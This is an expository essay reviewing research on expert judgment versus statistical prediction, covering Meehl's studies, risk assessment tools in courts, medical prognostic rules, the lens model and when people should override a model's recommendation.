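# Expert judgment versus statistical prediction, and when people should override AI recommendations

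## Expert judgment, statistical rules and overrides

Federal probation officers in the United States decide how closely to supervise each person on their caseload with help from the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which sorts people into categories by how likely they are to reoffend. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, in *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018), gives its purpose as making supervision after conviction more effective and efficient. If the PCRA puts a man in the low-risk category, but the officer has read his file, talked with him and thinks the category is wrong, the officer can move him to a higher one. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, call this power the supervision override. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* summarizes the courts' policy,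 which requires certain grounds for an override, such as a sex offense, persistent violence or mental health issues.

It is harder to say whether the officer should use the power. The formula handles every file the same way. The officer may know things about this man that the forms don't record, but may also give weight to things that don't matter, such as his manner in the interview. Researchers have studied disagreements of this sort since the 1920s, first in criminology and psychology and later in economics, law and computer science. They have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and have asked whether experts who see a formula's output improve on it when they depart from it. A court or hospital deciding whether its staff may overrule a model needs to know what happens when they do, but much of the older evidence only compares experts with formulas.

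### Collecting facts and combining them

Clinical judgment is a prediction that a person makes by combining information mentally. The word "clinical" covers every profession here, including loan officers and parole boards as well as psychiatrists. A statistical rule, which older papers also call actuarial or mechanical prediction, is a fixed procedure that always gives the same output for the same inputs. It can be simple. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) classifies regression equations and computer programs as rules, but also a bare tally of favorable factors or a cut-off on a single variable.

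Both definitions concern how someone combines information, not where the information comes from, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) point out early in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*. A rule can take a human impression as an input, so the dispute is not between hard test scores and human impressions. A nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" can go into a formula just as an age can.

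Dawes and colleagues describe a 1972 study by Einhorn in which pathologists looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a form of cancer. The pathologists rated each slide on nine dimensions and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating bore almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings on the individual dimensions modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had found useful information in the slides but did not combine it well when they judged overall severity.

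The boundary is not perfectly sharp because, as Dawes and colleagues concede, a clinician's overall "gestalt" impression could count either as another input to a formula or as a way of combining inputs. Still, the distinction gives the probation officer an alternative to overriding the formula. The officer can record the impression in a form the formula can use, then use later outcomes to test whether it deserves any weight.

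### From parole tallies to Meehl's book

The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons by counting how many of 21 factors, such as the nature of the crime, age and previous offenses, were favorable or unfavorable. Every factor had the same weight. Prison psychiatrists also judged the parolees' prospects, and *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gives the figures for two of them. These psychiatrists were right in 85 and 80 percent of the cases where they predicted success, against 76 percent for the tally, but in only 30 and 51 percent of the cases where they predicted failure, against 69 percent for the tally. The psychiatrists could call a case doubtful and make no prediction, while the tally had to cover everyone, so the comparison if anything favored the psychiatrists.

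In 1941 Wittman tried a 30-item scale for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were themselves psychiatric impressions, some quite speculative, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman weighted the items by judgment, drawing on earlier studies. The scale was more accurate than the psychiatric staff in all five outcome categories. It was right for 90 percent of the patients who went into remission, while the staff were right for 52 percent. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85 percent for the scale and 49 percent for the staff.

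Two years later Sarbin studied predictions of student grades. A clerk at the University of Minnesota put the high school rank and aptitude score of 162 freshmen into an equation that came from an earlier sample. Five counselors, four of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. For women, the correlation with actual grades was 0.69 for the counselors and 0.70 for the equation. For men, it was 0.35 and 0.45. Grove and Meehl call the gap for men significant, whereas Meehl had earlier reported no significant difference between the methods. With only 73 men in the sample, the earlier reading seems safer. On either reading, the results show no benefit from the counselors' interviews and inventories.

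A larger study of freshman grades, by Melton, came closest to the modern question of when people should override a recommendation. Fourteen counselors made predictions for 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and three were more accurate, though not significantly. When counselors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they still tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, a result of borderline significance. But the weak counselors predicted as well as the good ones once they had the equation's predictions.

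Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered these studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He counted between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were, and in all but one the rule did as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later rescored the exception as a tie because its statistics were inflated. Later meta-analyses, with many more studies and subjects, reached the same conclusion. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces passages in which Meehl cautions that nearly all the studies he gathered predicted one of three things: success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Most had not reported results for individual clinicians, so nobody could tell whether a few clinicians were consistently better than the formula.

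In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find that most instruments in use still rest on classical statistics. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, adds up nine factors with rounded weights. COMPAS, the best-known commercial tool, appears to work much like a linear regression. In machine learning, a program fits many candidate formulas to past data and keeps the one with the smallest error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one such system in real use for predicting crime, at the Pennsylvania parole board. They suspect that machine learning adds little when the inputs are a handful of facts such as age and criminal record. Its gains are largest with text, images and sound.

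Language models differ from everything Meehl reviewed because they do some of the collecting of information as well as the combining. A language model can process interview notes directly, while an older rule could use them only after a person had coded them. A model that picks its words partly at random can also return two different risk estimates for the same file, so it counts as a statistical rule only if its operators remove the randomness.

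### Three questions about a model

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people tend to treat as one when they debate overrides: how well the model predicts, whether it predicts better than the person would alone, and whether the person decides better with the model's output than without it.

Their notation shows why the answers can differ. Y is the outcome, such as whether a defendant is rearrested. The model has only the recorded facts, X, and its prediction is f(X). A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is unrecorded facts about the case and ε is noise, such as fatigue or the defendant's demeanor. Comparing f(X) with Y measures how well the model predicts, and comparing its errors with the judge's shows whether it predicts better than the judge. The judge may do better because of U, or worse because of ε or because g handles X badly. The question about decisions is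 separate, since a judge who sets bail or a sentence may be weighing deterrence or retribution along with the risk.

A statistical model can outperform experts and still predict poorly. Dawes and colleagues report that the ratings of parole interviewers in Pennsylvania barely predicted outcomes over the following year; the highest correlation with any outcome was 0.06. A model with three variables reached a correlation of 0.22, but that explained only about 5 percent of the variation in outcomes.

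By contrast, validation studies find that the PSA predicts better than chance. Yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when Ben-Michael and colleagues compared its bail recommendations with judges' unaided decisions, the PSA made more errors and was needlessly harsh. The same team ran the first randomized field trial of such a tool in court, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see them. The validation studies gave no reason to expect so little benefit, though a trial of that size is better at ruling out a large benefit than a small one.

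Someone deciding whether people may override a model must often choose between a person who can overrule it and the model alone. Comparing people's decisions with and without the model doesn't quite address that choice. In an experiment by Green and Chen that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants who saw an algorithm's predictions did better than those who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. A manager who compared only the two groups of participants would keep people in charge, even though the algorithm's better performance is a reason, on accuracy at least, to take their discretion away.

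### What an override can do

Professionals often object that they use both methods and that the two complement each other. Grove and Meehl reply that professionals must still choose between the methods when they disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant to dental school will do well, and the dean's committee predicts from the same facts that he will do poorly, the school has to decide which prediction to follow.

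An override is a person's decision to set aside a model's recommendation in a particular case. Some overrides are stops, which halt the recommended action without substituting another decision, as when the officer declines to move the man onto the low-risk schedule and sends the file to a supervisor. Others are replacements, which substitute the person's own decision, as when the officer assigns him to a higher category. A replacement is harder to get right than a stop, because the officer must be right about what to do instead and not only about holding the recommendation back. The override right is the authority to do either, together with its conditions, such as the list of grounds in the federal policy.

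For a choice between two options, there are four possible results.

| | The person overrides | The person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | Harmful override: a correct recommendation is lost | Correct acceptance |
| The model is wrong | Useful override: the person catches an error | Missed override: the error goes through |

A ban on overrides empties the left-hand column, so it prevents useful overrides as well as harmful ones. With more than two options, the table needs another entry for overrides that replace one wrong decision with another.

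When a recommendation rests on a probability, a single outcome cannot show whether it was right or wrong. If one in ten people in the low-risk category reoffends, the category is still accurate. An officer who had overridden the score for one of those people could not claim, from that outcome alone, to have seen something the model missed. Telling whether the officer did takes many cases, which researchers summarize with a few standard measures.

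### Reading the numbers

The share of correct predictions is misleading when the outcome is rare. If fewer than 5 percent of a group reoffend, as in an example from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time but useless. Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome ranks above a randomly chosen case without it. For example, if two reoffenders have scores of 8 and 5, and three non-reoffenders have scores of 6, 3 and 2, there are six ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender. The reoffender has the higher score in every pair except 5 and 6, so the AUC is five out of six, or about 0.83. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUCs from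 0.64 to 0.73, so a person with additional information could, in principle, predict considerably better.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged, though the predictions may then be badly off. Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and the frequencies that follow. If a model gives 200 people a 10 percent risk, about 20 of them should reoffend. If 40 do, the model has underestimated their risk by half, however well it ranks them. An officer who feels that "low" is too low may have noticed this kind of error, in which case the remedy is to correct the score for everyone rather than override it case by case. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

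Experiments on people who work with a model are also hard to compare, because one team may count correct diagnoses while another measures the error in a price forecast. Hedges' g puts such results on a common scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction because small samples exaggerate the figure. Suppose 20 officers who see a model's output average 74 points on a prediction test, 20 officers who do not see it average 70, and the standard deviation in each group is 10. The difference is 0.4 standard deviations, and the correction factor is 1 − 3/(4 × 40 − 9), or about 0.98, so g is 0.39. This compares the officers who saw the output with those who did not. The officers who saw it could still have scored below the model alone, so readers need to check which comparison a positive g describes.

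## Comparing experts with statistical rules on the same cases

Researchers can test whether a rule predicts better than an expert by giving both the same cases and counting their errors once the outcomes are known. Well over a hundred studies have tried something like this, and on average the rules were modestly more accurate. However, many of the comparisons were unfair, and the most common flaws favored the rule.

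### What a fair comparison requires

In a fair comparison, the expert and the rule predict the same outcome for the same people. The researchers test the rule on people whose data they did not use to build it. They also decide beforehand, and state, whether the expert may have information that the rule does not use.

Studies often don't test both methods on the same people. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) examined 46 studies of how well professionals predict offending without a tool. Only 12 also scored the same people on a risk assessment tool, and 25 measured the professionals alone. When a study has no tool scores, a reviewer who wants to compare the methods must take the tools' accuracy from other studies. But the 46 studies followed people for periods ranging from a week or less to more than five years,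 and some samples came from prisons and others from psychiatric hospitals. An apparent difference between the methods could therefore be due to differences between the samples, which could favor either method.

In other studies, the experts made no prediction, so the researchers inferred one. Nineteen of the 46 studies used legal decisions as a stand-in. If staff recommended releasing someone, for example, the researchers assumed that the staff considered that person low-risk. But a judge may think a man is fairly dangerous and still release him because his offense was minor or the jail is full. The researchers may then count a wrong prediction that she never made, which favors the rule. Twelve more studies used other stand-ins, such as whether a patient had completed treatment. Only 15 recorded an explicit judgment of risk.

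Studies like these contributed to an early belief that clinicians can hardly predict violence. In 1981 John Monahan reviewed the five studies then available and estimated that clinicians were right at most a third of the time. The American Psychiatric Association cited the early findings to the US Supreme Court in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), arguing that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness, but the Court rejected the argument. Critics later pointed out that many of the studies had examined release decisions. In 1994 Mossman reanalyzed the older research and found that clinicians did modestly better than chance.

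The one-third figure is also less bad than it sounds, because predictions that a rare event will happen are usually wrong. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* cites a 2012 review by Fazel and colleagues, in which only 41 percent of the people classed as high-risk by structured violence-prediction tools went on to commit a violent offense.

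Even an explicit prediction can change the outcome. A clinician who thinks a patient is dangerous may delay the discharge or arrange closer supervision, and if the patient then harms nobody, the prediction counts as wrong. In 38 of the studies that Viljoen and colleagues examined, the professionals made their judgments as part of their real work. Researchers made the structured ratings only for research, so nobody acted on them, which again favors the rule in the comparison.

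A rule also looks better than it is when researchers test it on the cases they used to build it. Regression finds the weights that fit those cases best, but part of that fit is luck that won't carry over to new cases. In Mossman's reanalysis, statistical models had an AUC of 0.89 on the samples used to build them and 0.71 on new ones. Viljoen and colleagues could check this in ten studies, nine of which had not tested the model on a new sample.

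How much the expert should see depends on what the researchers want to know. A study that gives the expert and the rule the same facts tests how well the expert combines them. If the expert also interviews the applicant, the study tests the expert's whole way of working, which is closer to what an employer or a court has to decide about. Giving the rule facts that the expert lacks makes the comparison unfair. This may have happened in an Iranian emergency department, where a score called the mSOFA predicted deaths better than senior residents did. *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* notes that the score used laboratory results the doctors had not seen when they made their predictions. Four of the 46 studies of offending made the opposite mistake by giving clinicians the results of standardized psychological tests and still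 calling their judgment unaided.

Feedback during a study can improve people's predictions. In 2018 Dressel and Farid found that members of the public, working from descriptions of real defendants, predicted reoffending about as accurately as the risk assessment tool COMPAS. But the participants learned after each of their 50 predictions whether it was right, which practitioners seldom do. In a 2020 study by Lin and colleagues, the tools were significantly more accurate than participants who received no feedback. Results can also favor a statistical rule when its designers run the study. Palo Alto University cites a 2013 analysis in which studies by a tool's own designers reported about twice the predictive validity that independent studies found.

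### Reviews across many fields

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior and found the rules about 10 percent more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16 percent. In every analysis, more than a third of the studies had no clear winner. The rules' advantage did not depend on the task, the type of expert or the expert's experience. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, although one might expect them to learn something from it that the rule lacks.

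Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2006 about mental health practitioners. They drew 92 effect sizes, which are results put on a common scale, from 67 studies. In the most rigorous group of studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than clinicians. For predictions of violence or crime, the figure was 17 percent, according to Palo Alto University. The gap was smaller when clinicians knew the base rate, meaning how common the outcome was in the group. According to Viljoen and colleagues, the team called the evidence for statistical methods "not overwhelming" and asked both sides for more restraint.

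The averages in these two reviews are hard to apply to a particular decision because they combine tasks ranging from vocational assessment to psychiatric diagnosis. Each review includes ten or fewer studies of offending, so a court that cites the 10 percent figure is relying mostly on evidence from other fields.

The evidence on hiring and admissions is narrower and better controlled. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, included a study only if it tested experts and a formula against the same outcome. They tried to match the information available to each, and when they could not, they allowed the experts to have more but not less. They found 25 usable samples in 17 studies, though in several the experts and the formula made predictions for different numbers of people. The table gives the average correlation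 between the predictions and what later happened.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's correlation with job performance is more than 50 percent higher than the experts'. Kuncel and colleagues calculated that an employer who hires three in ten applicants loses about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that its tests and interviews could have brought if experts, rather than a formula, combine the information. The near tie in the last row is weak evidence that the two methods predict equally well, because the experts' figure is based on only 161 students.

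The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, but some of the gaps are too large to trust. In one sample of 35 workers, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with job performance, compared with 0.35 for the assessors' predictions. The formula's weights for six kinds of information had been fitted to just those 35 people, so part of its success must be due to luck. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Under the strictest correction, the formula no longer predicted better than the experts for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not outperform it on either.

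The eight samples in which the formula added or averaged the scores with equal weights are more persuasive. Such a formula has no fitted weights, so luck in the fitting cannot explain its success. It had a higher correlation than the experts in all eight samples, by 0.07 to 0.17.

### The dispute over risk assessment

In criminal justice, Viljoen and colleagues questioned whether the evidence supported the claims people based on it. In a 2021 umbrella review, which is a review of earlier reviews, they found nine that compared structured and unaided predictions of offending. The six that concluded which was better all favored structured methods, but none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unaided judgment. Four of the six meta-analyses among these reviews examined statistical models that researchers had built for their studies and that no court or clinic used. The other two examined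 real tools but took the accuracy of unaided judgment from a different set of studies.

The underlying studies were also weak. About two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, before most of today's tools existed, and 41 of the 46 had a high risk of bias. Even when researchers tested both methods on the same people, they generally decided which was better by comparing the two figures, without checking whether the difference was statistically significant.

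Viljoen and colleagues concluded that this evidence did not meet a standard common in medicine. They still expected the tools to outperform professionals in a proper test. They registered a plan for a new meta-analysis before doing it, which limited their freedom to pick whichever analysis gave the result they hoped for.

Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) carried out that plan in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*. They included only studies that compared the two methods directly, and found 31, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgment did. The result held when the team allowed for the risk of bias, and across populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

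This answers the main objection raised in 2021, that the reviews had not compared the two methods directly. It does not show that the advantage is large, since with so many judgments even a small difference can be statistically significant. Adjusting for bias also cannot fully recover what would have happened if clinicians had not acted on their own predictions. Still, a court can now reasonably assume that a well-tested tool will predict reoffending better than its staff would unaided. This does not settle whether staff who have seen the score should be free to depart from it.

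### Why medicine looks different

Medical studies give rules much less support. In *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians with prognostic models, which predict how a patient's illness will turn out. The median AUC, a measure of how well predictions rank patients by risk, was 0.73 for models and 0.71 for clinicians. In 124 comparisons of how well models and clinicians ranked patients, models did better in 31, clinicians did better in 35, and the difference was not significant in 58.

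The models were better calibrated, though only four studies compared calibration. Calibration matters when a decision depends on the size of the risk, such as whether to give a patient a dangerous treatment. Thirty-nine of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so the evidence for a tie in ranking is no stronger than the older evidence that statistical rules outperformed experts in other fields.

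Results in diagnosis are similar. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 46 comparisons of rules with clinicians, covering 13 conditions. They looked at how many patients each method cleared of the disease and how many of those patients had it. In 36 comparisons, the rule and the clinicians missed disease in similar proportions of patients, but in nine of those the rule did better because it cleared more patients. The rule missed more disease in eight comparisons and less in two, but in both of those two it also sent more healthy patients for further tests or treatment.

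Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences between doctors and rules come from where their thresholds are set. One of their studies covered 8,138 emergency patients, of whom 7 percent had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The researchers counted a patient as cleared by a doctor if the doctor put the risk below 15 percent. The PERC rule, a checklist, caught 96 percent of the clots, while doctors caught 71 percent. But the checklist cleared only 24 percent of the patients, compared with 67 percent for the doctors. With a lower cut-off, the doctors would have caught more clots and cleared fewer patients, so the figures do not show that the checklist was better at telling who had a clot.

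Doctors may do about as well as statistical rules partly because they have help. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, clinicians made their judgments in a study that had them collect data in a structured way, often including the facts that the rule used. The form partly aided their judgment by directing their attention to facts that mattered. Familiarity with a rule can have the same effect. *Mortality Prediction in Hip Fracture Patients* hid the risk scores from physicians, but acknowledges that the physicians may have known what goes into the scores and used the same facts.

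Doctors also have information about the case that the model lacks, such as the patient's history and how ill the patient looks. This could be why, in *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, standard warning scores did not clearly outperform the judgment of triage staff. The staff may even have been better at spotting patients for whom treatment could still change the course of the illness.

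Some medical rules are also tested on a different population from the one used to develop them, which is a harder test. Sanders and colleagues included only rules that had been tested this way, whereas most of the models in the older studies of offending had not been. A rule can lose accuracy when it is used on a new population. The Iranian study of emergency patients used scores developed in Western countries, and according to the study, this is one reason they performed differently there.

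The choice of outcome may also favor the clinicians. Hospital Healthcare describes a review by Veldhuis and colleagues in which clinical judgment predicted admission to intensive care better than risk scores did, but was only about equal at predicting deterioration or death. Clinicians decide who goes to intensive care, so a nurse who predicts an admission is partly predicting what colleagues will do when they see the same signs, which is easier than predicting the illness itself.

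Other flaws in the medical studies favor the rule. Researchers often calculated the rule's score afterward from the records, and many did not say whether they already knew the patient's diagnosis.

These explanations concern what the doctors knew, where the rule came from and what it had to predict, so they could hold even if doctors are no better than psychiatrists or admissions officers at combining facts. A hospital can check all three factors before it assumes that its own doctors will match a model.

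### What a tie implies

Machine learning models sometimes predict only about as well as experts. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, Pontén, Flygare and colleagues (2024) used data from a Swedish trial of online therapy for teenagers who injured themselves. After a face-to-face assessment, clinicians used their "clinical hunch" to predict whether each patient would be free of self-injury after treatment. The researchers gave the same task to a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees. They gave the model 44 facts, selected to match what the clinicians could see.

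The clinicians had an AUC of 0.65 and the model 0.70. The clinicians were right about 63 percent of the patients and the model about 67 percent, but the difference was not significant. They made different kinds of mistakes. The clinicians were too hopeful, identifying 74 percent of the patients who stopped injuring themselves but only 52 percent of those who did not. The model identified 61 and 72 percent of these groups. Because the clinicians made predictions for only 131 patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference in overall accuracy. It also provides little evidence about newer AI that can work directly from an interview, since the random forest had only a table of recorded facts.

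If an expert and a rule are equally accurate, cost is a reason to choose one over the other. The counselors in Sarbin's study predicted grades no better than the equation, so a university that wanted only the predictions could have skipped the counselors' interviews. When cost is considered, the many studies in which Grove and colleagues found no clear winner count in favor of the rule.

A statistical rule saves less money when a professional has to gather the facts it needs. A doctor must examine a patient with chest pain whether or not the hospital uses a checklist for blood clots, and after the examination, the doctor's own estimate costs almost nothing extra. The rule saves money only if it replaces some of the expert's work or if its predictions lead to fewer unnecessary tests.

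Some medical researchers draw the opposite conclusion when a rule and clinicians perform equally well. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* reports that they recommend comparing a new rule with clinicians early in its development. If the rule adds nothing to clinical judgment, they argue, neither using it nor studying its effects on care is warranted. They assume a hospital where doctors will make the judgment anyway, so a rule that only matches them is an extra expense. An organization that pays experts mainly to make predictions has to decide instead whether the experts justify their cost.

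An expert and a rule that are equally accurate overall may still be wrong about different cases. If so, a person who could tell which cases each gets wrong might improve on the rule by overriding it. Pontén and colleagues gave the clinicians' predictions to the random forest as a further input, and its accuracy did not improve. The clinicians predicted about as well as the model, but their hunches seem to have contained little that it could not already get from the recorded facts. On that evidence, letting them override the model on a hunch would probably not have made the predictions more accurate.

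## Why simple rules match or beat experts

Experts usually have the facts that a rule uses, and often more, yet they seldom predict better. Psychologists mainly blame the way people combine information. People judge the same case differently on different days, give facts the wrong weight, and neglect how common the outcome is. They also often never find out whether they were right. Someone who overrides a model is prone to the same errors.

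### Inconsistency and the lens model

Unlike a formula, a clinician "has his days", as Goldberg (1970) puts it in *Man Versus Model of Man*, when boredom, fatigue or illness affects his judgment. This variation is unrelated to the patient, so it can only make predictions less accurate overall. Still, when Navandi, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026) surveyed 585 clinicians for *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, 80 percent said they combine information by clinical judgment and 11 percent by a statistical method.

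The lens model, which grew out of work by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates inconsistency from other causes of error. A researcher takes a set of cases with the same recorded facts, called cues, and fits two linear formulas. The outcome formula predicts what happened from the cues. The judgment formula predicts what the expert said from the same cues, so its weights describe how the expert uses them. The expert's accuracy is then

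r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every term is a correlation:

- r is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the outcome formula's predictions. It measures how far the cues can predict the outcome.
- Rs is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the judgment formula's predictions. It is high when the expert weights the cues the same way in every case.
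- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 when the expert gives the cues the right relative weights.
- C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is positive when the expert's departures from his or her usual weighting tend to match what the outcome formula misses.

Suppose a parole officer weights the cues perfectly (G = 1) and knows nothing useful beyond them (C = 0). The cues predict reoffending with a correlation of 0.60 (Re). If she were perfectly consistent, her accuracy would also be 0.60. If her consistency (Rs) is 0.80, her accuracy falls to 1 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, and her predictions explain 23 percent of the variation in outcomes instead of 36 percent.

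She could make up the loss with knowledge that the formula lacks. The two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so a C of 0.25 would add 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.12 and bring her back to 0.60. A useful override would draw on this knowledge. It may be a fact that nobody recorded, such as a threat the officer overheard, or a pattern in the recorded facts that a linear formula cannot represent, for example if unemployment matters only for younger men. A more flexible model might find that pattern without her, but no model can use the threat unless someone records it.

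C is a limited guide to overrides because it summarizes all the cases together. A decisive fact that turns up once in a thousand files barely affects it, even if the officer spots that fact every time. Rs reflects both inconsistency and the reliable use of unrecorded facts, since either makes an officer depart from her judgment formula. Giving her the same files twice tests her consistency directly. According to Goldberg, a linear formula can often predict an expert's judgments about as well as the expert's own reliability allows, which suggests that much of the departure is noise.

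### Typical values

The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collects lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. These averages come from that version. The version published in 2008 has 249 tasks, so its figures may differ slightly. The last column gives G·Re, the estimated accuracy of formulas fitted to people's own judgments and used in their place. Such a formula is perfectly consistent, so Rs is 1 and the term with C disappears.

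| Tasks | r | G | Re | Rs | C | Model of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 200 with novices | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 27 with experts | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

The overall averages come mostly from novices doing laboratory tasks, often with artificial data that left nothing to know beyond the cues. The experts had a much higher C. Replacing them with models of their own judgments would have gained almost nothing, because losing their extra knowledge would have nearly cancelled the benefit of consistency. A formula fitted to the outcomes did far better, at 0.74, though overfitting inflates that figure. The experts' main weakness in these tasks was therefore how they weighted the cues. This doesn't necessarily mean that experience makes people worse at weighting, because the experts faced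 different tasks from the novices. When Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for some of the differences, expertise had no significant effect on G.

Weighting cues gets harder as their number grows. G, which measures how closely a judge's weighting of the cues matches the best linear weighting, averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the example of two applicants to graduate school, one with an admission test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. To compare them, a professor has to decide how many test points a tenth of a grade point is worth, but few professors know how widely either number varies among applicants or how well it predicts success.

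Consistency helps little if the weights are wrong, as recent tests of language models show. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a small model, Llama 3 8B, graded each answer three times and gave identical grades for 97 percent of the answers, but on mathematics its grades had a correlation of only 0.03 with human grades. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied the lens model to language models judging whether a person or an AI had written a message. Most of the models that had been through post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had a negative G, between −0.49 and −0.61, which means that greater consistency would make their predictions worse. Several treated long words as a sign of AI, though people used more of them in these messages.

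### Clinicians against models of themselves

Goldberg wanted to improve predictions in jobs where nobody has reliable records of outcomes, such as judging which callers to a suicide prevention center are in real danger. Without those records, a researcher cannot fit a formula to outcomes, but can fit one to the expert's judgments and use it in the expert's place, which psychologists call bootstrapping.

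Goldberg tested the idea on data in which 29 clinical psychologists had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from their 11 scores on a personality test, the MMPI. He fitted a linear formula to each clinician's judgments. For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the formula matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician did. The average correlation with the actual diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians. The formulas did better even though psychologists believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores, which should have put a linear formula at a disadvantage.

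The formulas had no information about the true diagnoses, so their advantage could only come from consistency. The advantage also held on cases that weren't used to build the formulas. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it still beat the clinician it modeled in 72 percent of comparisons.

The clinicians had some valid knowledge outside the linear model, but their average C was 0.08, and they would have needed about 0.13 to match their own models. Averaging all 29 clinicians' judgments gave a correlation of 0.35, better than modeling a typical clinician, because their random errors partly cancelled out. But averaging requires 29 people to judge every case, and a simple formula derived from actual diagnoses reached 0.44.

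*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) found that models of experts were more accurate overall than the experts themselves, with no clear difference between fields or between experts and novices. But the people did better in 10 of the 39 comparisons it lists from medicine, business, education and psychology. For example, managers who predicted which life insurance agents would succeed beat models of their own judgments by 0.08. Most of the differences in either direction were below 0.10, so the benefit of consistency alone is usually small.

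### Why rough weights lose little

Goldberg's result seemed to mean that clinicians have a sound policy but apply it erratically. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this by replacing the clinicians' weights with random ones. They put all the cues on a common scale and decided in advance whether each should count for or against the outcome. A computer then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each dataset. They also tried equal weights. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome, with the fitted formulas tested on new cases.

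| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

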